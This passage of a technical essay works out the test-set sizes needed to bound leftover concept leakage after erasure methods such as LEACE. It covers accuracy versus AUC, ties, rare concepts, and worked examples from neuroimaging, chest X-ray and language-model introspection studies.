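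Langford warns against normal intervals mainly because they fail when a classifier is almost always right. They can extend beyond 100%, and if the classifier makes no errors on the test set, the interval has zero width even though the true error rate may not be zero. The normal approximation works best for a near-chance probe on balanced data, where several hundred examples are enough for the normal and exact methods to give nearly the same answer.

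If an almost-perfect classifier makes no errors on n examples, the exact method puts its true error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the error rate is below 0.01 therefore takes 300 examples, and showing that it is below 0.001 takes 3,000. The requirement grows as 1/δ rather than 1/δ² because the variance of the answers shrinks along with the error rate. For a probe near 50%, the requirement grows as 1/δ² because its answers vary as much as right-or-wrong answers can, however small its excess over chance.

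### Concepts with more than two classes

Some concepts have more than two values, such as a person's occupation. If there are k equally common classes, a guessing probe is right with probability 1/k. The variance of each answer is then

$$\frac1k\left(1-\frac1k\right)=\frac{k-1}{k^2},$$

which is 0.25 for two classes, 0.19 for four and 0.11 for eight. For a tolerance that is small compared with 1/k, the evaluator can put this number in place of 0.25 in the formula. The one-sided requirement falls from 1.55/δ² with two classes to 1.16/δ² with four and 0.68/δ² with eight.

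Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, used the exact binomial distribution to calculate the scores that a classifier must exceed to be significantly above chance at the 5% level:

| Test examples | 2 classes (chance 50%) | 4 classes (chance 25%) | 8 classes (chance 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| 100 | 58.0% | 32.0% | 18.0% |
| 400 | 54.0% | 28.5% | 15.2% |

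The margin over chance is smaller with more classes. It also halves in every column between 100 and 400 examples, as the square-root rule predicts. The paper labels these numbers as minimum scores, but matching one is not quite enough, because with two classes and 20 examples a guessing classifier reaches 70% or more about 5.8% of the time.

Adding classes reduces the number of test examples needed only if the tolerance stays the same in percentage points. Because chance accuracy falls as classes are added, an excess of 0.05 is a 10% improvement on guessing between two classes but a 40% improvement on guessing among eight. To exclude a 10% improvement in both cases, the evaluator needs a tolerance of 0.0125 for eight classes. The test then needs about 4,300 examples with eight classes, compared with about 620 with two.

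### Small test sets in neuroimaging

Researchers who classify brain recordings faced this problem before the literature on concept erasure developed. They often train a classifier to tell from a recording what a person saw or intended. Their datasets can be very small because recordings are expensive. Combrisson and Jerbi wrote their paper because many such studies compared accuracy with 50%, as if the sample were infinite.

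To show the size of the error, they generated 100 datasets of random noise and assigned the examples to classes at random. They ran three common classifiers on datasets of 24 to 500 examples, using cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set. With fewer than 100 examples, two-class accuracy sometimes reached 70%, although there was nothing to learn. Repeating the cross-validation up to 20 times with new splits barely reduced the spread, because it added no new examples. Results were similar for real brain recordings made before each trial's stimulus or movement, when the signals should have contained no information about the labels.

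*Classifier uncertainty*, a later study by Tötsch and Hoffmann (2021), found the same neglect in other fields. They collected 24 classifiers from papers in chemistry, biology and medicine, with test sets of 8 to 350 cases. Only one came with confidence intervals, and the uncertainty in the measures they examined was often more than 20 percentage points. Their rule of thumb is that a 95% interval for accuracy is less than 2/√n wide. By this rule, the first decimal place of an accuracy such as 49.3% means little unless the test set has about four million examples.

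*Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on why small studies reported better results than large ones. Many small studies had claimed to recognise depression from brain scans with at least 80% accuracy. In a 2018 competition with scans from 2,240 people, 49 teams reached only 60% to 65% on a large independent test set.

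Flint and colleagues trained one classifier on 1,254 people from the competition data, half of them with depression. From 300 other people, they drew test sets of 4 to 150, with 1,000 draws for each size. They used the same classifier throughout, and its accuracy on a larger sample was 61%. Its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95% on test sets of 20 people, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and from 51% to 79% on test sets of 100, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Assuming each test set was drawn without replacement from the same 300 people, the binomial formula predicts standard deviations of 10.6 and 4.0 points.

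They also varied the size of the training set instead, training classifiers on as few as 4 people and testing them all on a fixed set of 300. Small training sets sometimes produced poor classifiers but not inflated scores. With 20 training examples, the scores ranged from 32% to 69%. A dummy classifier that guessed without using the scans gave the same general pattern as the real one, which confirmed that the inflated scores came from the size of the test set.

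Small test sets produce scores that are too low about as often as too high. Flint and colleagues suggest that the published record looks optimistic because researchers are less likely to publish the low scores. Researchers working on concept erasure have the opposite incentive, because a low probe score counts as success. If they favour their best-looking results, small test sets will make erasers look more thorough than they are.

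## How many examples does AUC need, and is it cheaper than accuracy?

Accuracy records only whether the probe labelled each test example correctly, while AUC also uses the order of the probe's scores. For the same numerical tolerance, AUC needs about a third more examples than accuracy. But an excess of 0.01 in AUC usually reflects a smaller leak than the same excess in accuracy. If the evaluator sets both tolerances to match the same leak, AUC typically needs about a third fewer examples.

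### The random error in an AUC

The AUC of a test set is the fraction of all pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the positive example scores higher, with ties counting half. Statisticians call this the Mann–Whitney statistic, from a 1947 test of whether values in one group tend to be larger than values in another.

With 500 women and 500 men in the test set, the AUC of an uninformative probe has a standard error of 0.018. The test set contains 250,000 pairs of one woman and one man, and the standard error would be 0.001 if these pairs were independent. But each woman appears in 500 pairs, and a woman with an unusually high score ranks above the man in most of hers.

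The calculation uses each example's *placement*, which is the share of the opposite class that it outranks. If the scores carry no information and never tie, a woman is equally likely to land anywhere in the men's ranking. Her placement then has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, and so does each man's. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, the variance of the AUC is close to 1/(12n₁) + 1/(12n₀). Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, give an exact formula for any pair of score distributions, which in this case reduces to

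$$\text{Var} = \frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0} \approx \frac{1}{3n}\quad\text{for } n \text{ examples in balanced classes.}$$

The standard error is therefore about 0.577/√n, compared with 0.5/√n for accuracy. When the classes are unequal, most of the error comes from the smaller one. Putting 1/3 in place of 0.25 in the earlier calculation gives the number of examples needed to exclude an excess AUC of δ, with a 5% error rate and 80% power when nothing is left:

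$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2}{3\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.06}{\delta^2}.$$

To show that the excess lies within ±δ, the evaluator needs about 2.85/δ².

| Tolerance δ for excess AUC | Examples needed to show that the excess is below δ | Examples needed to show that it lies within ±δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 820 | 1,140 |
| 0.02 | 5,200 | 7,100 |
| 0.01 | 20,600 | 28,500 |
| 0.005 | 82,000 | 114,000 |
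| 0.001 | 2.1 million | 2.9 million |

Detecting an excess takes about as many examples as excluding it, as it does for accuracy. *Optimal Sample Size Planning for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-Test* (Happ, Bathke and Brunner, 2018) gives a general formula for detecting a difference. For balanced, untied scores near chance, the formula also gives 2.06/δ² at these error rates. The smallest detectable excess is about 1.44/√n, or 0.045 for 1,000 examples and 0.014 for 10,000.

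### When the simple formula is not enough

The figure of 1/(3n) applies when both classes have the same distribution of scores, which an AUC of 0.5 doesn't guarantee. Suppose half the women score −1, the other half score 1, and every man scores 0. The class means are equal, as a linear eraser would make them, and the AUC is 0.5 because each man outranks exactly half the women. Yet the rule "woman if above 0.5" labels all the men and half the women correctly, for an accuracy of 75%.

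The AUC also varies more from one test set to another than the simple formula predicts. The women's placements are all 0 or 1, with a variance of 1/4, and the men's are all ½, so the variance of the AUC is 1/(4n₁), or 0.5/n for balanced classes, which is 50% above the usual figure. This is the worst case, because the variance cannot exceed AUC × (1 − AUC) divided by the size of the smaller class. An evaluator can therefore plan for 3.1/δ² examples without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

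The evaluator can estimate the variance of the AUC from the scores. The most common method, published by DeLong and colleagues in 1988, measures how much the placements vary within each class, divides each variance by the size of its class and adds the results. It works for any AUC and allows the score distributions of the two classes to differ in shape. Brunner and Konietschke show that it is slightly biased and recommend an unbiased estimator, first published by Bamber in 1975. The difference matters mainly in small samples. For 500 untied scores that carry no information about the concept, DeLong's estimate of the variance is only 0.2% too high on average.

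Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula estimates the standard error of an AUC from only the AUC and the two class sizes, so it is useful for planning a test when the expected AUC is far from 0.5 and for checking a published result without access to the scores. He and colleagues' neural-network probes reached AUCs of about 0.90. At an AUC of 0.90 with 500 examples in each class, the Hanley–McNeil standard error is 0.010, while the simple formula gives 0.018.

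Hanley and McNeil derived their formula for exponentially distributed scores, and Brunner and Konietschke reject it because it can be wrong for other distributions. The formula was meant to be conservative, but exponential scores do not produce the largest possible variance. At an AUC of 0.5 it equals the simple formula, so it also underestimates the error in the example with women at −1 and 1.

### The same leak in accuracy and AUC

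A fair comparison holds the leak fixed and asks how many examples each measure needs to exclude it. *Separation*, written d′, is the distance between the mean probe scores of the two classes, in within-class standard deviations. Suppose the scores in each class are normal with the same spread, the classes are balanced, and the cut-off is halfway between the means. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right), \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

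where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. The cut-off is d′/2 from each class mean. The √2 appears because AUC compares two random scores, and their difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of one score. For small d′, excess accuracy is about 0.20d′ and excess AUC about 0.28d′.

The excess AUC is therefore √2 times as large as the excess accuracy. The variance of the AUC is only 4/3 times as large, so AUC needs (4/3)/2, or two-thirds, as many examples as accuracy does.

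An evaluator could also compare the two classes' mean scores directly. For normal scores with equal spread, this is the most efficient test of a shift between the classes:

| Separation d′ to exclude | Excess accuracy | Excess AUC | Examples for accuracy | Examples for AUC | Examples for mean scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.056 | 970 | 650 | 620 |
| 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 3,900 | 2,600 | 2,500 |
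| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 15,500 | 10,400 | 9,900 |

The *relative efficiency* of two tests is the ratio of the sample sizes they need for the same power. Relative to the test of means, accuracy has an efficiency of 2/π, or 0.64, and AUC 3/π, or 0.95. Accuracy is less efficient because it treats a score just above the cut-off the same as one far above it. AUC uses the ranks of the scores and ignores only the distances between them. When the scores are normal, the ranks preserve nearly all the evidence.

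The factor of √2 also helps when comparing published AUCs with accuracies. He and colleagues found AUCs of 0.538 to 0.554 with linear probes. If the probe scores were roughly normal, these AUCs would correspond to accuracies of only about 52.7% to 53.8% on balanced data. A reader who compared them directly with another paper's accuracies would overestimate the difference between the two papers' erasers.

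AUC has another advantage when the cut-off is badly placed. A near-chance probe may give every biography a probability close to 0.5, so a small error in the constant it adds to each score can put most biographies on one side of the cut-off. Placing the cut-off one standard deviation from the midpoint reduces the excess accuracy by 39% but doesn't change the AUC.

But the one-third reduction in examples depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, a small shift raises both measures above chance by the same amount, and accuracy needs a quarter fewer examples than AUC. In the example with women at −1 and 1, no AUC test can detect the leak, because the true AUC is 0.5.

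The choice between accuracy and AUC therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If an employer will make yes-or-no decisions, the evaluator can limit the gap between women and men directly by testing accuracy with a tolerance of 0.01, which takes 15,500 examples. Testing AUC with a tolerance of 0.014 takes about 10,300, but it limits the gap to the same degree only if the scores are close to normal with equal spread.

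### Simulations of the power lost

In *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2017), Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues studied how much power researchers lose by testing a classifier's accuracy instead of testing for a difference in means. Their basic simulation had 40 examples, each with 23 normally distributed measurements. They raised one class's mean on every measurement by 0, 0.25 or 0.5 standard deviations. For each setting, they generated 1,000 datasets and computed each p-value from 300 shuffles of the class labels.

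The accuracy tests used linear classifiers, scored either by four-fold cross-validation or on their own training data. They were compared with tests of means, including Hotelling's T², which extends the t-test to many measurements at once, and variants designed for small samples. All the tests had false-positive rates below 5%. The tests of means were more powerful, most clearly for the shift of 0.25. Their advantage shrank when the data had heavy tails, and it disappeared in some simulations with correlated measurements, where the difference between the classes lay in a direction with little variation.

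Rosenblatt and colleagues then applied one test of each kind to brain scans of about 200 people, who had each heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. The test of means found 1,232 brain regions that distinguished the two kinds of sound. The accuracy test found 441, including 399 that the test of means also found.

These results don't measure the advantage of AUC over accuracy, because none of the tests used AUC. They also reflect the difficulty of training a classifier on very few examples, whereas the 2/π efficiency applies to a probe that is already trained. Using theory from *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing*, Rosenblatt and colleagues calculated that an accuracy test needs at least 6.3 times as many examples as Hotelling's test when half the data goes to training. For a trained probe with normally distributed scores, the corresponding ratio is π/2, or about 1.57.

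Another part of the loss comes from the limited number of values accuracy can take. If a probe guesses the labels of 40 balanced examples, it gets at least 25 right about 7.7% of the time and at least 26 right about 4.0% of the time. A test at the 5% level must therefore require 26, which makes it stricter than intended. This problem shrinks as the test set grows and hardly matters with thousands of examples.

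Rosenblatt and colleagues accept that an accuracy test is appropriate for checking whether a particular predictor can extract the information. For a linear eraser, a test of means is also appealing, because linear guardedness holds exactly when the class means are equal. An evaluator can run this test on held-out vectors without training a probe.

### What ties do to the error

The 2.06/δ² formula assumes that no two scores tie. Ties reduce the random error, sometimes greatly, because a tied pair always contributes exactly ½.

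If a probe outputs only "woman" or "man", its AUC is the average of its accuracy on women and its accuracy on men. If it outputs "woman" for a share q of each class, the variance of the AUC for balanced classes is q(1 − q)/n. At q = 0.5 this is 0.25/n, the same as for accuracy, so an AUC computed from labels instead of scores needs as many examples as accuracy does. At q = 0.05 the variance falls to 0.0475/n, and excluding an excess of 0.01 takes about 2,900 examples instead of 20,600. Excluding that excess is a weaker finding here, though, because a probe that outputs "woman" for only 5% of the examples cannot have an excess AUC above 0.05, even if all of those outputs are correct.

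Happ and colleagues describe a planned trial for patients with diabetes. Researchers expected 85% of one group and 90% of the other to have normal levels of a protein in their urine, with the rest in two higher categories. About 77% of the pairs made up of one patient from each group would tie. To detect the difference between the groups with 90% power, a formula that ignores ties requires 5,334 patients, while one that includes them requires 1,754. In simulations, the smaller number gave the intended power.

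An evaluator can create ties by accident. If a near-chance probe's probabilities all lie between 0.49 and 0.51, saving them to two decimal places leaves just three possible scores.

In the extreme case, the probe gives every example the same score. Every pair ties, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 on any test set, its variance is zero, and the confidence interval has no width. With only ten test examples, an evaluator could appear to rule out leakage above any tolerance. The bound is correct for this probe, but it would be the same if the eraser had removed nothing. A logistic regression probe can fail this way when it is trained on the same data as a LEACE-type eraser.

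### A bound of 0.15 percentage points

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a very tight bound on a near-chance AUC. The study tested whether language models can report changes to their own internal computations. Ferrara altered a model's internal vectors while it processed a benchmark question, then asked the model whether anything had changed. In a matching sham run, the model received the same question with no alteration. The AUC measures how well the model's answers distinguish altered runs from sham runs.

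Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the AUC was about 0.5007. Ferrara used the two one-sided tests in reverse to find the tightest margin the data supported. The excess over 0.5 was below 0.15 percentage points (0.0015) with p < 0.0001, and below 0.11 points at the usual 5% level. Because these margins came from the results, they are exclusion bounds in Zhang and Yang's sense.

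By the 2.06/δ² formula, excluding an excess of 0.0015 with 80% power would take about 916,000 examples, but Ferrara had only 22,432 answers. If the scores for those answers were independent and untied, the standard error would be 0.39 percentage points, and an upper bound would lie about 0.63 points above the estimate. Ferrara's published bounds imply a standard error of only about 0.02 points.

Ties explain a small part of the difference. The models' answers were in effect yes or no. They reported a change 0.14 percentage points more often in altered runs than in sham runs, which gives an excess AUC of half that, 0.07 points. Each model also nearly always gave the same answer. The published AUC and d′ values imply that Qwen reported a change in about 2.5% of runs and Mistral in about 95%. With both models' answers pooled, ties alone would reduce the standard error from 0.39 to about 0.31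 points.

Pairing explains most of the rest. Ferrara estimated the error with a bootstrap, repeatedly redrawing the test questions and recalculating the AUC while keeping the altered and sham answers to each question together. Differences between models or questions then cancel, and only pairs with two different answers add to the error. If the answers differ in a share s of n independent pairs, the standard error is about ½√(s/n). A standard error of 0.02 points therefore implies that the answers differed in roughly 0.2% of the 11,216 pairs, or around two dozen.

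The bound is so tight because the models almost always gave the same answer whether or not Ferrara had altered anything. The vectors still contained information about the alteration, since linear probes trained on them distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral.

In a smaller experiment, Qwen's answer was "no change" in all 190 runs with a usable answer, which gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. It also had to give a confidence rating, which averaged 0.858 in sham runs and 0.620 in altered ones. Using that rating as the score gave an AUC of 0.647 for distinguishing the two kinds of run. Ferrara therefore treats a zero-width interval as a sign that the answers did not vary, not as a precise estimate of zero.

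The bound also leaves out errors unrelated to sampling. For example, the main analysis dropped every pair that contained an unusable answer. When Ferrara instead counted unusable answers as reporting no change, the pooled d′ moved from 0.004 to −0.122.

Erasure tests rarely have natural pairs, since each biography belongs to one person with one recorded gender. Ties can still make an AUC look more precise than expected. For balanced, untied scores near chance, the upper bound should lie about 0.95/√n above the observed AUC, or 0.03 for 1,000 examples. An evaluator who gets a much smaller margin should check how many distinct scores the probe produced and what share of woman–man pairs had tied scores.

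## What does a rare or unbalanced concept cost?

Excluding an excess accuracy of 0.01 takes about 15,500 test examples if half of them have the concept. Many concepts are rarer. For example, only 7.4% of the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied show a chest tube. The share of examples that have the concept is its *prevalence*, π. When π is far from one half, plain accuracy can miss even large leaks. Balanced accuracy and AUC still work, but at 1% prevalence they need about 25 times as many examples as at 50%.

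### Why plain accuracy fails

Suppose 5% of examples have the concept, and a probe's scores are normally distributed in each class, with means 0.2 standard deviations apart (d′ = 0.2). Always answering "no" is right 95% of the time. The probe's signal is small but real, with an AUC of 0.556 and an accuracy of 54% on balanced data.

To beat the constant guess, the probe must answer "yes" only where the concept is more likely than not. The odds start at 1 to 19, so a score has to multiply them by at least 19. A score x standard deviations above the average negative multiplies the odds by exp(d′x − d′²/2), which means that x must be at least

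$$\frac{\ln 19}{0.2}+\frac{0.2}{2}\approx 14.8.$$

No realistic test set contains a score that extreme, so in practice the most accurate rule is to answer "no" every time. Its excess accuracy is zero to more than 40 decimal places.

Much milder imbalance does similar damage:

| Prevalence | Lowest score worth a "yes" (standard deviations above the average negative) | Best excess accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
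| 50% | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.556 |
| 45% | 1.1 | 0.008 | 0.556 |
| 40% | 2.1 | 0.0008 | 0.556 |
| 5% | 14.8 | 0.000 | 0.556 |

Stronger signals also barely raise accuracy when the concept is rare. At 5% prevalence, a separation of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76 but a best excess accuracy of only 0.0001. A separation of 2 gives an AUC of 0.92 and a best excess accuracy of 0.0095, so an eraser that left this much behind would still meet a tolerance of 0.01.

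Accuracy causes the same problem when researchers use it to choose a classifier. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011), a study of how class proportions affect decision trees, warns that accuracy strongly favours the common class and sometimes leads to classifiers that never predict the rare one.

### Comparing a probe with the majority guess

An evaluator may still want to report excess accuracy when the imbalance is mild. The constant guess's accuracy also has random error, because the share of positives varies from one test set to another. Since the probe and the constant guess are tested on the same examples, the evaluator should compare them example by example, as in Singh's comparisons of compressed models with their originals.

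They disagree only where the probe names the rarer class. If it does so on a share s of examples, the variance of the observed excess is close to s/n, and excluding δ with 80% power when the true excess is zero takes

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,s}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{6.19\,s}{\delta^2}.$$

At 45% prevalence, the best cut-off in the table makes the probe answer "yes" about 16% of the time. If such a probe has a true excess of zero, ruling out an excess of 0.01 takes about 9,900 examples. An evaluator who treated the two accuracies as independent would calculate about 30,600. If the test set is balanced by design, the constant guess scores exactly 50% and the usual 1.55/δ² applies.

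The formula gives a very small n when s is small, but this is misleading. A probe that never predicts the rarer class has s = 0 and passes on any number of examples, much as a probe with constant scores always has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

### Balanced accuracy and the prevalence multiplier

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative examples. Any guess that ignores the vectors has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5, however rare the concept is. A tolerance of 0.01 always allows the probe's rate of positive predictions to differ by up to 2 percentage points between the classes, as it does for plain accuracy on a balanced test set.

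The two accuracies come from different examples, so their errors are independent. Suppose a guessing probe answers "yes" half the time. Each answer then has a variance of ¼, and the test set contains nπ positives and n(1 − π) negatives. Averaging two numbers multiplies the sum of their variances by ¼, which gives

$$\text{Var} = \frac14\left(\frac{1/4}{n\pi}+\frac{1/4}{n(1-\pi)}\right)=\frac{1}{16\,n\,\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

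For balanced classes this is 0.25/n, the same as for plain accuracy. For any other prevalence, the variance is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{4\pi(1-\pi)},$$

and so is the required test set. The factor is about 2.8 at 10% prevalence, 5.3 at 5% and 25 at 1%.

AUC has the same multiplier, because the Mann–Whitney variance for an uninformative probe with untied scores comes to 1/(12nπ(1 − π)), which is 1/(3n) for balanced classes. For a tolerance of 0.01, the requirements are:

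| Prevalence | Multiplier | Examples for balanced accuracy | Positives among them | Examples for AUC | Positives among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 15,500 | 7,700 | 20,600 | 10,300 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 43,000 | 4,300 | 57,000 | 5,700 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 81,000 | 4,100 | 109,000 | 5,400 |
| 1% | 25 | 390,000 | 3,900 | 521,000 | 5,200 |

*Towards computational fluorescence microscopy* (2018), a study on predicting the molecular features of breast tumours from tissue images, derives this factor from Hoeffding's inequality. By its calculation, n examples at 10% prevalence are equivalent to 0.36n balanced ones. Predictions of CDH1 mutations had a higher balanced accuracy than predictions of PIK3CA mutations (0.655 against 0.593), but the PIK3CA result had the smaller p-value because its classes were closer in size. The p-values correspond to about 165 balanced examples for CDH1 and 470 for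 PIK3CA.

### The number of positives sets the limit

In the table, the total sample size rises from 15,500 to 390,000 as the concept becomes rarer, but the number of positives falls only from 7,700 to 3,900. It can't fall much further, because the error from the positives remains even with unlimited negatives. Excluding an excess balanced accuracy of 0.01 would still take about 3,870 positives, half the number that a balanced test set needs.

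In studies that compare people who have a disease (cases) with people who don't (controls), epidemiologists' rule of thumb is that going beyond four controls per case adds little. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, calculated that going from one control per case to four brings the smallest detectable effect 20.9% closer to no effect, and that no number of controls can bring it more than 29.3% closer. The same percentages apply to the smallest detectable excess of a near-chance probe. If a study tests at the 5% level and has 20% power with one control per case, even 100 controls per case raise its power only to about 35%.

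Katki and colleagues argue that extra controls help more when the significance level is very strict. At the level usual in genetics, 5 × 10⁻⁸, a study with 20% power reaches 65% with four controls per case and 84% with 50. If a positive example costs c times as much as a negative, the cheapest design has √c negatives for each positive, so four negatives per positive is cheapest when a positive costs 16 times as much.

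A small class can make a result imprecise even if the other class is well sampled. Tötsch and Hoffmann, in *Classifier uncertainty*, examined a test for cocaine purity that its developers had tried on 26 high-purity samples and 8 low-purity ones. The test recognised all 26 high-purity samples, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from 89% to almost 100%. It recognised 6 of the 8 low-purity samples, with an interval from 43% to 95%. More high-purity samples would not have narrowed the interval for the low-purity class.

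*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) uses this dependence to plan test sets. The evaluator chooses how precisely to measure the share of positives that a classifier catches, then uses an inequality such as Hoeffding's to calculate how many positives the test set needs. For a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points, Hoeffding's inequality gives 738 positives, regardless of the number of negatives.

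*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) mentions recent concerns that AUC may mislead when events are rare. By the standard error formula, though, the random error in AUC depends mainly on the number of events rather than their rate. With 4,000 positives, the standard error of a near-chance AUC is about 0.005 whether they make up 1% or 10% of the test set.

Having few positives also makes each score noisier. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for binary classifiers, shows that if a random guesser gives a fixed number of "yes" answers, its balanced accuracy rises by the same amount for each positive it labels correctly. With 10 positives among 1,000 examples, that amount is about 5 percentage points.

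Normal approximations also become less reliable. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), every case where confidence intervals for accuracy contained the true score too rarely came from an imbalanced dataset, as did 18 of the 23 such cases for balanced accuracy. An evaluator with only a few dozen positives should use exact intervals for each class.

### When an evaluator may add positives

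The true balanced accuracy and AUC depend on how the probe scores each class, not on how common the class is. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* makes this point about AUC and disease prevalence. *Classifier uncertainty* likewise treats prevalence as a property of the data and the two within-class accuracies as properties of the classifier. Medical researchers rely on this when they include more patients with a rare disease in a test set than a random sample would contain.

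An evaluator can do the same. If a large collection already has labels for a 1% concept, they can draw 7,700 positives and 7,700 negatives at random and exclude an excess balanced accuracy of 0.01 with about 15,500 examples instead of 390,000. This saves computation but not labelling. If the collection is unlabelled, finding 7,700 positives by labelling random examples would take about 770,000 labels, more than the original 390,000. Extra positives save labels only if the evaluator can find them with less labelling than random sampling requires.

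The cheaper way must not favour positives that are unusually easy or hard for the probe. For instance, searching radiologists' reports for "chest tube" might mostly find the tubes that are easiest to see. Choosing examples because the probe gave them high scores would be worse. The two classes must also come from comparable sources, as Katki and colleagues stress for cases and controls. If all the extra positives came from a second hospital, the probe could score above chance by detecting that hospital's X-ray machine.

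Copies of existing positives add no information to a test set. Suppose an evaluator has 34 positives and 3,174 negatives and copies each positive ten times. The formula's standard error for the AUC falls from 0.050 to 0.016, but the actual error stays the same. Copying positives in the probe's training data affects which probe the evaluator gets, but not the validity of the test. Giving both classes equal weight in training, as He and colleagues did, has a similar effect.

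Plain accuracy on an enriched test set does not carry over to the population. To estimate excess accuracy for a concept with prevalence below one half, the evaluator has to put the true prevalence back in:

$$\text{excess accuracy} = \pi \Pr[\text{yes}\mid\text{positive}] - (1-\pi)\Pr[\text{yes}\mid\text{negative}].$$

A probe that classifies 54% of positives and 46% of negatives as positive is 54% accurate on balanced data. At 1% prevalence, its accuracy is still 54%, which is 45 points below that of always guessing negative.

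### Chest tubes in patients without a collapsed lung

A concept can be much rarer within the groups that matter than overall. Doctors use chest tubes to treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone strongly predicts whether a patient has a tube. To find out what the erased vectors reveal beyond the diagnosis, He and colleagues compared images with and without a tube separately among patients with a pneumothorax and among those without one.

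A tube is visible in 39% of the images with a pneumothorax but in only 170 of the 16,041 without one, or 1.1%. Divided among five test folds, this left:

| Diagnosis group | Images with a tube, per fold | Images without a tube, per fold | Standard error of an uninformative AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | about 251 | 389 | 0.023 |
| No pneumothorax | 34 | 3,174 | 0.050 |

The group without pneumothorax has five times as many images as the group with it, but twice the error. Its 3,208 images are only as informative as about 135 balanced ones, and the smallest excess AUC detectable in a single fold with 80% power is 0.12.

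*Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* takes from earlier literature one benchmark for medical scoring systems, which is 100 events (positive cases) in the validation sample. Each fold has a third as many positives. Even 100 positives would give a standard error of 0.029 and a smallest detectable excess of about 0.07. The benchmark is less suitable here because it suits models that are meant to predict well, and these probes are supposed to fail.

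He and colleagues combined the two groups into one "conditional" AUC, weighting each group by how many pairs it has of one image with a tube and one without. The group without pneumothorax has about 108,000 such pairs and the group with it has 98,000, so the group without it, which is noisier, gets 52% of the weight. The standard error of the combined score is about 0.028 per fold. Weighting the groups by their precision would lower it to 0.021, but patients with a pneumothorax would then get 82% of the weight, and a leak confined to patients without one could go unnoticed.

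Averaging over the five folds uses all 170 rare images. If the folds' errors are independent, the standard error falls to about 0.022 for the group without pneumothorax and 0.013 for the combined score. Ruling out an excess AUC of 0.02 in that group alone would still take about 1,300 images with a tube, nearly eight times as many as the collection has.

The shortage also affected the choice of probe. In each fold, He and colleagues planned to choose between a logistic regression and a neural network by conditional AUC on validation data. Those data contained only 1 to 9 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, so they had to use overall AUC instead. For two of the three image models, this sometimes selected the weaker probe. The reported conditional AUCs were 0.671 and 0.648, while the neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

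### A margin from shuffled labels

To set their noise-based margin for leakage, He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis group of the probes' training data, so the probes had no real signal to learn. They then measured the probes' conditional AUC on test images with true labels. The margin was the 97.5th percentile of these scores minus 0.5, or 0.02 if that was larger.

The X-ray experiment used 20 shuffles, which gave a margin of 0.0785. The celebrity-face experiment used 10 shuffles for each combination of 10 attribute pairs and four image models, or 400 shuffles in all, and its margin was 0.0233.

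Twenty shuffles are too few for this purpose. The 97.5th percentile of 20 values lies between the two largest, so the margin depends on only two probes and could easily change noticeably with a new set of shuffles. There is also a 60% chance that all 20 values fall below the true 97.5th percentile.

The X-ray margin is also wider than the test set's random error would suggest. That error alone would put the 97.5th percentile about 0.056 above chance for one fold, or 0.025 for the average of five. The margin is probably wider because the probes were trained on shuffled labels but tested on real ones. Such a probe ranks the images more or less arbitrarily, and if the vectors still contain information about tubes, an arbitrary ranking will often correlate slightly with tube status, positively or negatively. Leftover information can therefore widen the margin meant to detect it. Shuffling the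 test labels while keeping a trained probe fixed would measure the test set's random error alone.

After LEACE, the conditional AUC for the main X-ray model was 0.771, with a 95% interval from 0.744 to 0.797. The interval is far above the threshold of 0.5785, which makes the finding of leakage more convincing.

The same margin is too wide to show that little information is left. If the scores are normal with equal spread, a probe with an AUC of 0.5785 can answer "tube" 11 percentage points more often for patients who have one than for patients who don't. In a follow-up analysis, He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same vectors they released, and logistic regression still reached AUCs of 0.564 for patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 for patients with it. Both AUCs are below the threshold, even though each is almost three standard errors above chance if the folds are independent.

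He and colleagues also used the margin to compare LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the class means within each diagnosis group. They required that the variant's conditional AUC exceed LEACE's by less than 0.0785, and called this number "a detection margin, not a tolerance for additional leakage". For two of the image models, TC-LEACE raised the conditional AUC by 0.025 and 0.023. Both increases were statistically detectable but below the margin.

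The data for the main X-ray model would have supported a smaller margin of 0.02. The model's conditional AUC was 0.004 lower with TC-LEACE (95% interval −0.021 to 0.014). Both erasers were tested on the same images, so much of the random error cancelled in the comparison.

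## How many examples count when they are related?

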